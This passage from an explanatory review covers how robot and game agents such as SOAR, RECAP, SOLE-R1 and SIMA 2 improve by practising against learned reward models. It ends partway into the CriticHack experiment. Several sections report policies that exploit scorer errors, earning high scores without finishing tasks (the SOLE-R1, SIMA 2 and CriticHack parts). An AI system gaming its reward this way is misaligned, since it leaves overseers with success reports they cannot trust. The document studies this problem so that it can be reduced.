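Keeping language out of the policy also limits what SOAR can learn. If the instruction says "spoon" and SuSIE wrongly generates an image of the gripper around a fork, the robot will reach for the fork, and more practice won't correct the image. The direct policy can learn what new words refer to, as its rise from 0% to 32% shows, but it also picks up the VLM's mistakes.

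### What people still supplied

Zhou and colleagues describe SOAR as having "no human in the loop". That is a fair description of the robots' practice, but the researchers wrote the task lists, chose the objects and put up plexiglass barriers to keep them from falling off the tables overnight. The policy also depended on BridgeData V2, which contains about 1.87 million recorded steps, more than four times as many as the robots added in the main experiments.

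Later systems need fewer demonstrations, but they still need some. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that Google DeepMind's model for running directly on a robot can usually adapt to a new two-armed body with fewer than 200 examples, not counting its earlier training data. The LfH experiment on the Franka arm also started from human demonstrations.

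AutoRT's language model already proposed goals without a task list, so the list was never essential for that. SOAR needed one because its VLM misjudged what the arm could do. In LfH, the VLM writes new instructions freely, but only after the robot has acted. Chen, Sima and colleagues note in *Intelligent Robot Manipulation Requires Self-Directed Learning* that people typically still direct goal setting, data collection and monitoring for robots in physical environments. They consider learning without resets or reliable rewards an open problem.

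Neither LfH nor the Gemini Robotics 2 models replace the barriers. Hansen and Xu report that their model can stop a humanoid when a person comes close and resume once the area is clear, but this doesn't keep objects from rolling off a table, and it isn't a substitute for physically protecting people. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the same feature in its earlier models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and the *Gemini Robotics ER 2* model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) prohibits using the newer model for safety-critical work.

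## Robots that practise against their own estimate of steps remaining

SOAR's VLM scored each attempt once, from its last frame, so a robot that had almost opened the drawer got the same score as one that had never reached the handle. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) score every step instead. They train a VLM to predict how many steps remain until the robot reaches its goal, and reward the robot whenever the prediction falls.

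Eureka's reward functions also give credit for partial progress, but they read variables such as object positions from the simulator. On a physical robot, engineers would need a way to measure each variable, and training a new policy for every candidate reward would take far too long. An estimate of the steps remaining needs only camera images and an instruction.

### Learning to imitate and to count down

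The first stage starts from PaLI, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, and a set of human demonstrations. For each moment t in a recording, the program picks a goal that the robot reaches at some later moment t′. Given the images and the goal, the model learns to predict the action that the person took and the number of steps remaining, t′ − t.

If a person pushes a blue cube to a green star and finishes at step 40, the image from step 28 gets the label 12. These labels require no human judgement because they come from the timing of the recording. The demonstrations don't have to be efficient, but the model learns how long the demonstrators would take, including their detours.

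The model assigns a probability to each possible number of steps remaining, and the mean of this distribution is its estimate, d(image, goal). In a simulated task, two arms had to fit a peg into a socket. The estimate rose when the policy dropped the peg and stayed high when it picked the peg up again at an angle that wouldn't fit. In another attempt, the socket began to slip out of the left gripper. The slip was barely visible in one of the four camera views, but the predictions immediately spread over a much wider range.

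### Practising with a frozen scorer

The second stage uses two copies of the model. One copy is the policy, which continues to learn. The other stays frozen and supplies both the reward and the success signal:

reward = d(image before the action, goal) − d(image after the action, goal)

success = 1 if d(image, goal) is at or below a very small number of steps, and 0 otherwise.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found this success check much more reliable than training the model to answer yes or no. Each round of practice has four steps.

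1. Attempt. The program chooses an instruction and the policy controls the robot.
2. Stop. The attempt ends when the frozen copy signals success, when time runs out or when a person intervenes.
3. Score. The frozen copy estimates the steps remaining for every image, and the program calculates the rewards.
4. Train. After enough attempts, the policy gets 16 updates with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that weights each action by the rewards that followed it. The program then discards the data and starts a new round.

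Suppose the estimates during an attempt are 12, 9, 10, 4 and 0.

| Action | Estimate before | Estimate after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | +3 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

The rewards add up to the total fall in the estimate:

(12 − 9) + (9 − 10) + (10 − 4) + (4 − 0) = 12 − 0 = 12.

When the rewards are added up, each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last estimates affect the total. A robot that moves from an estimate of 9 steps remaining to 10 and back gets −1 and then +1, so repeating the movement gains it nothing. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation.

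The cancellation is exact only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, but then a slow success would earn as much as a quick one. Ghasemipour and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces the return in the example to 9.88. If the robot went from 10 back to 9 and then to 10 again before making progress, its return would fall to 8.48. Discounting leaves a small reward for some pointless movements. A robot that alternated between 10 and 9 forever would earn about 0.53, because each gain comes just before the matching loss. But a robot that started at 10 and got one step closer each time would earn 6.5.

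Freezing the scoring copy prevents the updates that change the policy from also changing the estimates. Otherwise, the predicted number of steps could fall without the robot getting any closer to its goal. The two copies can also come from different points in the first stage, since the model may not be best at imitation and at predicting steps at the same time.

The disadvantage is that the frozen copy never learns from the situations the robot encounters during practice, so any mistakes in its estimates remain for the policy to exploit. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success rates could fall if practice continued too long, and they suggest better stopping rules to avoid over-optimizing the reward.

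### Practice compared with more demonstrations

Most of the experiments used LanguageTable, in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table. The policies practised instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". In simulation, a policy trained on 10% of the available demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time. Training on eight times as many demonstrations raised the success rate to 60%. Practice instead raised it to 75%, using a tenth as much robot time as the original demonstrations.

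On the physical robots, policies trained by imitation alone succeeded about 62–63% of the time, whether they had trained on 20% or 80% of the demonstrations. Practice raised both success rates to about 87–88%. The robots made only about 3% as many practice attempts as there were demonstrations of this type of task in the full dataset. Each experiment took about 20 hours, spread over five days.

One person supervised three or four robots at a time, whereas collecting demonstrations by remote control requires one person per robot. The supervisor reset a table when a block fell off or when nobody had shuffled the blocks for several minutes, and gave the model no information about which attempts had succeeded.

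The peg-and-socket task was harder because the policy had to control two arms. A policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice attempts outperformed one trained on 10,000 demonstrations and nearly matched one trained on 15,000. However, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the end of the socket, so the simulator added a small bonus for real successes. The experiment therefore didn't test the model's estimates alone.

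### Why pretraining mattered

PaLI was trained on large amounts of web images and text. To test how much this contributed, Ghasemipour and colleagues compared three scoring models in the simulated LanguageTable. The first was the normal PaLI model, the second combined a vision model and a language model that had never been trained together, and the third started with random weights.

The normal scorer led to the best policies. The scorer that started from random weights led to the worst, and it gave hardly any useful improvement with 10% or 20% of the demonstrations. The normal scorer with 20% of the demonstrations led to better policies than the second scorer with 80%.

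The researchers used all three scorers to train the same kind of policy, which started from the normal PaLI model. They varied only the scorer because the alternative models had produced much worse policies in the first stage. The results are therefore direct evidence that web pretraining improves the reward itself.

### A banana in place of the blocks

The most ambitious experiment replaced the blocks with an artificial banana. No demonstration had included a banana, so the policy, the rewards and the success check all had to generalize. The banana is also harder to push than a block, because a push in the wrong place makes it spin.

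After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%. The policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips, which stopped the banana from spinning. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe this as a new skill that goes far beyond the demonstrations. The pushing technique was new, but the policy had already practised with blocks, and it succeeded with the banana in most attempts before practising with it. The demonstrations also included instructions to move blocks to particular parts of the table. The experiment is good evidence that practice can adapt a skill to an unfamiliar object, but the robot didn't have to learn an entirely different kind of task.

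A separate test moved the model from physical robots to the simulator. Its success rate there rose from 22% to 59%, about the same as imitation achieved with 80% of the simulator's own demonstrations.

The team also tried to automate the choice of goals by training another PaLI model to generate instructions from images of the table, then gradually replacing the block instructions with the generated ones. Success improved on all types of task, but they left the experiment out of their main results because some operators had set up the tables incorrectly. The method in the main results therefore has a learned reward model but no goal generator.

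### What people supply in three later systems

Three later systems also use learned estimates of progress to train physical robots. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLAC, which can output both rewards and actions. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy produced by RECAP, a system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that learns from human corrections as well as practice. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's reasoning about video as the only reward.

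| System | What judges success during practice | Demonstrations of the task | Other human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps-remaining rewards | The frozen copy | Many with blocks, none with the banana | Occasional resets |
| VLAC | The VLAC model | About 100 | Optional extra demonstrations and choice of starting positions |
| RECAP | A person | A set for each task | Corrections and resets |
| SOLE-R1 | No separate judge, only a progress score | None | Resets |

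### VLAC: comparing two images

VLAC takes two images and an instruction, and estimates how much closer the second image is to completing the task. Its training labels come from the order of the frames, as with steps remaining, but they measure progress as a share of the time left. In a recording that ends at frame 20, moving from frame 10 to frame 15 covers half of the remaining time, so the label is +0.5. The reverse pair gets −1, because it goes back 5 frames when only 5 remained. Going back and forth under these labels therefore produces a net loss of reward rather than zero.

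Some training pairs had an instruction from a different recording and were labelled 0, which teaches the model not to reward movement unrelated to the task. Because the labels don't require action data, VLAC could learn from more than 3,000 hours of video of people, along with about 1,200 hours of robot data.

VLAC outputs either a progress score or a movement, depending on the prompt. It writes movements as text, such as "x: −47mm". In the robot experiments, however, Zhai and colleagues used two separate VLAC models. One with 2 billion parameters controlled the arm, and one with 8 billion scored the attempts and decided when the task was done. The smaller model first learned from about 100 remote-controlled demonstrations.

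On four tasks, including unfolding a mat and scooping rice, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. But if the robot went too long without a success, the policy quickly got worse and almost never recovered. The researchers tried three ways for people to help.

| Help from people | Sweeping | Bowl | Mat | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Start from difficult positions | 100% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
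| Demonstrate where the policy fails | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Replay demonstrations throughout training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Zhai and colleagues say that every kind of help improved success on all the tasks, but two kinds had lower scores for rice. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The stronger argument for human help is speed, since it made learning about 50% more efficient.

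Using more robots also saved time. With eight robots, the policy reached 80% success on the bowl task after 64 attempts per robot, or about 25 minutes. Two robots needed 325 attempts each, or about two hours. The total fell only from 650 attempts to 512, so most of the time saved came from working in parallel. Each robot in a group of four needed 147 attempts. A single robot working alone needed about the same number, so it learned from far fewer attempts in total. Zhai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fact that the single robot's background never changed, while the groups had to cope with several backgrounds.

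### RECAP: labelling good and bad actions

VLAC's training recordings show successful attempts, as do many of the demonstrations used for other progress estimates. In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that estimates based only on progress through a recording are often too smooth and can miss subtle failures.

RECAP addresses this by learning from failures too. After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. Each step subtracts 1 point, and failure subtracts many more. A value model, V, learns to predict the total points from any moment to the end of the attempt. This total is minus the number of steps remaining if the attempt succeeds, and a large negative number if it fails.

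RECAP then calculates the advantage of the robot's actions over the next N steps:

advantage = rewards during the N steps + V(afterwards) − V(before).

Suppose the model predicts 12 remaining steps, and three steps later it predicts 4. The advantage is −3 − 4 + 12 = +5, so the robot is five steps further along than predicted. If the second prediction is 10 instead of 4, the advantage is −1. Ghasemipour and colleagues' method would give a reward of +2 for the drop from 12 to 10, but RECAP counts it as slow progress because the drop took three steps.

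A value model helps to find mistakes that cause trouble only later. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π*0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that picks up part of an espresso machine at the wrong angle and then can't insert it. The robot fails during insertion, but a good value model would already predict trouble after the bad grasp.

RECAP trains the policy to imitate all the actions, including the bad ones. It adds "Advantage: positive" to the policy's input if an action's advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the robot is at work, the input always includes "Advantage: positive". As in hindsight relabelling, a poor attempt becomes a correct example of something else, in this case of a low-advantage action.

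A person can also take control during an attempt and show the robot how to recover. RECAP always labels these corrections as positive, even though people sometimes correct the robot badly. Corrections are most useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. The robot's own attempts are better for learning about small differences, such as which movements save time.

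After each round, RECAP retrains the value model on all the data collected for the task. The value model can therefore learn about new situations, unlike a frozen scorer, and the human success labels keep its estimates based on real outcomes.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes, which are much longer and more delicate tasks than pushing blocks. Practice and corrections more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot succeeded more than 90% of the time on every main task except varied laundry. It made espresso for 13 hours without a break and, according to Physical Intelligence, assembled and labelled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory.

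Two experiments used no corrections. In the first, four robots collected 300 attempts at folding T-shirts in each of two rounds. Success passed 90% after the first round, and the second round mainly made the robot faster. The other experiment targeted one mistake, folding a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

These results depended on a lot of human work. The original policy had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For box assembly, each round included 600 attempts that the robot made alone and 360 that people monitored, correcting the robot where necessary. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't fully autonomous, because people still label the results, make corrections and reset the scene.

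### SOLE-R1: video reasoning as the only reward

SOLE-R1 comes closest to removing people from the scoring. The robot's policy starts with random movements and receives no demonstrations, success labels or simulator rewards. An 8-billion-parameter VLM compares the current camera images with earlier ones, briefly explains in writing what has changed, and estimates progress on a scale from −100 to 100.

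The reward is the estimate itself, scaled and limited to a fixed range, instead of the change in the estimate, so a robot can earn reward by waiting. Suppose an attempt lasts 20 steps and progress rises by 5 points per step. Before scaling, limits or discounting, a robot that finishes earns a total of 1,050. One that stops at 50% and stays there earns 775, or 74% as much. With rewards for changes in progress, it would earn half as much as the robot that finished. Schroeder and colleagues tested potential-based shaping but found that the simpler reward was sufficient.

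An overestimate is particularly harmful with this kind of reward because the robot can keep collecting the reward. So the researchers trained the VLM on many examples of failure. In simulation, they inserted random actions into good demonstrations so that the robot missed or dropped an object. They also played short sections of real videos backwards to show progress being undone.

The SOLE-R1 experiments covered 40 tasks, 34 in simulation and 6 on a physical Franka arm. Policies trained with SOLE-R1's rewards reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 supplied the rewards and 5 when Gemini did. Both GPT-5 and that Gemini model now have successors. VLAC's rewards led to almost no success, but VLAC's own experiments began with a policy that already succeeded about 30% of the time.

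When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the reward, the robot often found behaviour that earned a high score without completing the task. With SOLE-R1, failures more often came from a reward too flat or noisy to learn from. The researchers reviewed attempts by hand and found that falsely perceived success was the main error in 9% of cases for SOLE-R1, 42% for GPT-5 and 38% for Gemini 3 Pro. SOLE-R1 more often missed brief events, such as a gripper touching an object.

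Training without the simulated failures led to more reward hacking. Training without the written explanations mostly made the rewards flatter, so the robot got less credit for small but important steps such as closing its fingers around an object.

The physical tasks were simple, such as closing a drawer or picking up a can. People reset the scene between attempts, and the policy couldn't rotate the gripper. Each SOLE-R1 experiment took up to two hours, with one training run per task. An attempt counted as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if it then dropped the can.

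SOLE-R1 can also guide a policy that has already learned from demonstrations, but the gains are modest. On a long task in a cluttered scene, its rewards raised a vision-language-action model's success rate from 2% to a median of 12%, while sparse rewards didn't help.

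## SIMA 2: Gemini sets and scores tasks in virtual worlds

People still chose the tasks for the robots that trained on SOLE-R1's rewards. In experiments with SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games, Gemini models both set the tasks and scored the attempts. Practice is also easier to automate in a game than with a robot, because a game can restart from a saved point without anyone having to put objects back by hand.

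### An agent that plays from the screen

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a relatively small model that responds quickly enough for live play. The agent receives an instruction and recent images of the screen. It writes text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements, and it can also reason in writing and talk to the user. It has no access to the game's internal data, so it has to locate objects such as a campfire from the screen images.

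SIMA 2 first learned by copying people. In some recordings, a player explored freely and described their actions afterwards. The SIMA Team notes that these descriptions aren't causally tied to what the player intended. The captions that Sumers and colleagues used have the same weakness. In other recordings, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so the words came before the actions.

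The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Most came from people who explored the games from random starting points and suggested tasks. The team found more by running the checking programs over recordings of human play. Whenever a program detected a completed goal, the team paired that goal with a nearby point in the game. This resembles hindsight relabelling with exact checks.

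Gemini's general knowledge was not enough without this training. Across ten training environments, the ordinary Flash-Lite model completed only 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. SIMA 2 came close to human performance on the same kinds of task. The self-improvement experiments rely on playing and judging being different skills, since a model that can't gather berries may still be able to recognize from a video that another agent has.

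### One cycle of practice

The full self-improvement process has five steps.

1. Set a task. One Gemini model, the task setter, gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out from the current point in the game.
2. Attempt. SIMA 2 plays, and the task setter can change the task as the situation develops.
3. Score. Another Gemini model, the reward model, gives the video of each attempt a score from 0 to 100. A score of at least 50 counts as a success.
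4. Store. A program adds the attempt and its score to a collection of the agent's own experience.
5. Train. SIMA 2 trains on this collection, and the improved agent makes the next set of attempts.

The researchers can change what the agent practises by rewording the task setter's prompt. They can also give the task setter the agent's latest evaluation results so that it sets tasks that target weak skills. The SIMA Team says the task setter can also follow the agent's performance during an episode and favour tasks likely to bring learning progress. OMNI calculates learning progress from success rates, whereas in SIMA 2 Gemini judges it directly.

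SIMA 2 does not relabel attempts with new instructions. If the task is to pick up sticks and the agent gathers berries instead, the attempt keeps its original instruction and presumably gets a low score. LfH would try to relabel the attempt as a success at gathering berries. SIMA 2 needs relabelling less because its task setter avoids tasks that are far too hard. Its scores, which range from 0 to 100, can also distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, even if both count as failures.

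How much this helps depends on the learning algorithm, which the SIMA Team doesn't name. If the agent only imitates attempts that score at least 50, score differences between failures have no effect, and every false positive becomes a bad demonstration. If training weights each attempt by its score, the agent can learn from a near miss, and a failure mistakenly scored 55 does less harm than one scored 95.

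The team also doesn't report how many attempts the agent made, how many rounds of training it needed, or which Gemini models set and scored the tasks, so we can't compare SIMA 2's efficiency with that of LfH.

Another unknown is how repeated practice affects the model's other abilities. After the initial training on games, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini model by 8% in coding, 15% in competition maths and 20% in advanced science, in relative terms. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest. It gives no corresponding figures for the agents that later trained on their own experience.

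### Calibrating the rubric

The reward model's prompt contains a rubric for scoring whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. An agent that walks to a bush and picks the berries should therefore score higher than one that first wanders around and opens several menus.

Scoring agents on how directly they act may partly prevent lucky successes from scoring well. An agent that stumbles on the right object while moving aimlessly should lose points, although an accident that looks deliberate could still get full marks.

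To calibrate the rubric, the researchers used a small set of recorded attempts that people had compared in pairs. For each pair, a person had decided which attempt carried out the instruction more successfully. The researchers developed the prompt so that Gemini's scores would match these preferences. If people preferred attempt A to attempt B, the scores S should satisfy

S(A) > S(B).

This condition concerns only the order of the scores. Suppose one version of the prompt gives A and B scores of 80 and 55, and another gives them 45 and 20. Both versions match the human preference, but with a success threshold of 50, the first counts both attempts as successes and the second counts neither. Preference pairs can therefore show that a rubric ranks attempts sensibly without showing that 50 is the right threshold.

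Ratings of individual attempts as successes or failures could determine the threshold. The SIMA Team collected such ratings to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models, but its description of this rubric mentions only preference pairs. It also doesn't report how often the final scores agreed with people. The LMA3 and OMNI-EPIC papers include such comparisons, and in both cases the automatic judgements were wrong often enough to matter.

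### Fixed tasks in an unfamiliar game

The first experiment used ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never trained on. Players gather resources, build a village and give its inhabitants jobs. The SIMA Team chose it partly because it had been available only since June 2024, so Gemini was less likely to have learned much about it than about an older game such as Minecraft.

To test whether the agent could improve from its own scored attempts, the researchers replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks written by people. The list included "Gather the berries", "Extinguish the campfire" and "Open the workshop hut menu". For comparison, people who had played ASKA for at least several hours did the same tasks, and the reward model scored their attempts too.

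At first, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than the human players' average. It learned to find unfamiliar objects, such as a rain collector, and to put out a campfire.

Training raised the scores, but it's less clear how much the agent's play improved. The same reward model produced both the training signal and the final results, and a policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues found such mistakes when they used a Gemini model to reward a simulated robot. The SIMA Team's rubric may work better, since the researchers calibrated it for games, but the published scores can't show this.

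The team had other ways to check the results. In its earlier comparison of SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 in ASKA, the team used programs that detect success from text on the screen. In several other games, five people independently rated each video. These programs can't check every task, and human ratings are expensive, but checking even a small sample would have shown whether success rates rose with the scores.

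SIMA 2's higher average score doesn't establish that it had become better at ASKA than experienced players. It had trained to raise this score, which includes marks for directness, while the players had simply learned to play the game. A player who looked around before picking up the sticks might lose points for something nobody would normally consider a fault.

A score above 50 on every task may not mean that the agent always succeeded. If each task's score is an average over several attempts, three scores of 80 and two of 20 would give 56, even though two attempts failed. The researchers also tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised, so this experiment doesn't show how well its new skills would transfer to other tasks.

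### Open-ended practice and the technology tree

In the second ASKA experiment, Gemini chose the tasks as well as scoring them. The researchers prompted the task setter to focus on skills needed to progress in the game, including gathering resources, crafting, building and using menus. SIMA 2 initially struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is very different from those in its training games. The task setter focused its tasks on this weakness, and the agent eventually learned to use the menu.

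This time, people gave the agent instructions and, without relying on the reward model, recorded how far it progressed through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player has to gather and build to unlock later parts of the game. The agent that had practised in ASKA built a shelter within an hour and progressed much further than either SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

The agent's progress through the game is the best evidence that its play had improved. A reward model can mistakenly give a high score for a shelter that doesn't exist, but a player can't advance in the game without the necessary materials and buildings. Advancing also required the agent to use its skills in sequence, which is harder than carrying out separate tasks from convenient starting points.

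But people decided what the agent should do next, and could presumably respond when something went wrong. The test therefore measured whether SIMA 2 could follow a useful series of instructions, not whether it could work out how to reach the shelter. The SIMA Team acknowledges that the agent still struggles with long, multi-step tasks.

The team doesn't say how many times it ran the test or whether all three agents received the same instructions. It also didn't test an agent that had practised random tasks in ASKA for the same length of time, so it's hard to tell how much of the progress came from Gemini's choice of tasks and how much came from spending time in the game.

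According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent can learn new games through self-directed play without additional human-generated data. This reasonably describes its practice in ASKA, since it didn't train on recordings of people playing that game. However, its basic ability to play came from people, as did the preferences behind the rubric and the decision to focus on game progression.

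### Practising in generated worlds

The third experiment replaced the game with Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds from a text description or an image. When the agent presses a key, Genie 3 generates what the agent would see next. Genie 3 could provide an almost unlimited supply of places to practise, but its worlds lack the on-screen messages and game rules that a program can use to check success. This makes a reward model that needs only video particularly useful.

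The researchers divided a set of realistic worlds into urban scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved finding something and moving towards it. In one urban scene, SIMA 2 had to find a lollipop in a candy store, and in one natural scene it had to reach a red mushroom.

Practice improved the agent's scores on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. In the natural scenes, where it hadn't practised, it scored higher than the original SIMA 2 on most tasks.

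The results in natural scenes show that the agent did more than memorize routes through particular streets and shops, but it could still have exploited the reward model, which scored both sets of tasks. For example, the model might have tended to give high marks whenever the target was in the centre of the screen, even if the agent was still some distance away. In that case, an agent that learned to turn towards a lollipop and stop could do the same with a mushroom, and its scores would rise in both kinds of scene.

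Human ratings of the natural scenes could have distinguished this from better navigation. The experiment is still encouraging, because it suggests that what the agent learned in one type of world can be useful in another. It is uncertain how well other skills would transfer, since navigation is one of the easier ones. Walking towards a visible object takes much the same key presses in a street as in a forest, while crafting tools or fighting enemies may work differently in every game.

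### Newer worlds and the step to robots

Google DeepMind presented SIMA 2 as a promising step towards robotics, and the SIMA Team suggests that a similar agent might eventually control a physical robot with a keyboard and mouse, but neither reports an experiment with a robot. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, was open to this possibility but said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games."

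In August 2026, SIMA 2 was still the latest version of the agent described in *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026). Moufarek and Bolton wrote only that its skills "may one day transfer" to real-world problems. The next stage of their research uses EVE Online, a space game whose economy and alliances have developed over more than 20 years. This stage begins with an offline copy of the game, away from human players.

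EVE Online should test some of SIMA 2's main weaknesses. The agent can remember only a short period of play, because a longer record would slow its responses. In EVE Online, a plan can take weeks or months, and an agent has to keep learning without forgetting earlier skills. Such long plans would also be a problem for SIMA 2's reward model, which scores a video of a single attempt. The benefit of a trade or an alliance might not appear until long after the video ends.

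*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor to Genie 3 that generates worlds with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. More realistic physics could make practice in these worlds more useful for robots, but it wouldn't correct a reward model that mistakes a near miss for a success.

Google DeepMind's robots use a separate series of models. Parada announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 without mentioning SIMA or robots that set their own practice tasks. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest model in the series, which is meant to make robots more dexterous, reliable and safe.

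In another Google DeepMind project, agents made progress in a game by writing code. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that the four agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times on the Easy setting and used an estimated $520 worth of tokens. Programs, like the notes kept by Cloos and colleagues' agents, are easier to inspect and reuse than changes to a neural network. But SIMA 2's approach needs only a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, so in principle it can work in any game that a person can play.

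## CriticHack: what a robot learns when the reward model is wrong

SIMA 2 failed most of its tasks in ASKA when practice began, and a Gemini model had to pick out the few successes. This is hard for any reward model, because when successes are rare, even a small error rate can mean that many of the attempts it accepts are failures.

### Rare successes and false positives

Suppose a reward model rejects 9% of real successes and accepts 9% of real failures, as LMA3's did in its designers' test. A robot makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 100 of them. The model accepts 91 of the successes and 81 of the 900 failures, so only 91 of the 172 accepted attempts, or 53%, are real. In general, the real share is

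s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f],

where s is the robot's success rate, m is the share of successes the model misses and f is the share of failures it accepts. With the same error rates, the real share is 91% for a robot that succeeds half the time and only 9% for one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

Methods that compare attempts within a group are especially vulnerable when the reward model accepts failures. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail and the model's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.91⁸, or 53%. When it does, training strongly reinforces a failed attempt, although the robot should have learned nothing from the group.

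False positives also seem to do more harm than missed successes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) compares artificial reward models that each make only one kind of error, and reports that false positives lower the final training score more. The robot learns the wrong behavior from a false positive, whereas a missed success only keeps it from learning from a good attempt.

This calculation treats the errors as random. As with SOAR's success labels, consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because training reinforces the behaviour behind them.

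### How accurate VLMs are as reward models

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLMs on 2,831 robot episodes involving 14 types of robot. Each model received a video and an instruction and rated the result from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The table shows how far some of the models' ratings were from the correct ones on average.

| Model | Average error, in rating levels |
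|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (the least accurate) | 1.61 |

The general-purpose models date from 2025, and several have successors that may do better. GPT-5 mini's result may overstate its ability, because it checked the labels before the human reviewers did and they could read its reasoning. This might explain why it beat the larger GPT-5.

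Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward 8B, a version of Qwen3-VL 8B, for this purpose. Their main difficulty was a shortage of failures, since most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. They therefore reversed hindsight relabelling by turning successes into failures. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on the shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short so that the robot appears to stop before finishing.

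Training on these artificial failures substantially reduced error. A smaller version, RoboReward 4B, had an average error of 0.85 with the full training data, 1.08 without the shortened videos and 1.45 without either kind of artificial failure.

To find out whether RoboReward 8B could replace a person, Lee and colleagues used it to train a physical WidowX arm on two tasks. They tested each resulting policy 20 times.

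| Source of the reward | Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Success at opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made some basic mistakes when scoring attempts to open a drawer. In one attempt, the gripper ended up to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. When the researchers asked for a detailed description of the video, the model described the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box. It gave another attempt 2 out of 5 although the drawer had opened.

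More accurate reward models also led to better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on recorded episodes is a good guide to how well a reward model will work in training. It is a reasonable guide on average, but a reward model that scores well on recorded episodes can still make mistakes that a policy will learn to exploit during training.

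### Robometer and the wrong object

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Robometer* that RoboReward 4B often gave the highest rating to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. This rating ended the attempt early and reinforced the error.

Their own model, Robometer, was one of the alternatives that Xu and colleagues compared with LfH. It learns from more than a million recordings. It learns to estimate progress from the timing of frames in successful demonstrations, and to predict which of two videos better completes an instruction. The comparisons let it learn from failed attempts even if nobody has rated their progress. Some pairs show two different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress score of zero.

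Robometer's rewards raised a physical arm's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward's raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and didn't improve with RoboReward. Training Robometer on the pairs had apparently made its rewards depend on the instruction.

### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) showed that Robometer has the same weakness when the two objects are similar enough. In the main experiment, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. The simulator measures the drawers directly, so these results don't depend on the reward model.

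The arm's policy first learned from demonstrations, then trained with PPO on 5,040 practice attempts. The only reward was Robometer's estimate, from eight video frames, of the probability that the attempt had succeeded. For comparison, other runs rewarded true task completion, meaning how far the middle drawer had opened.

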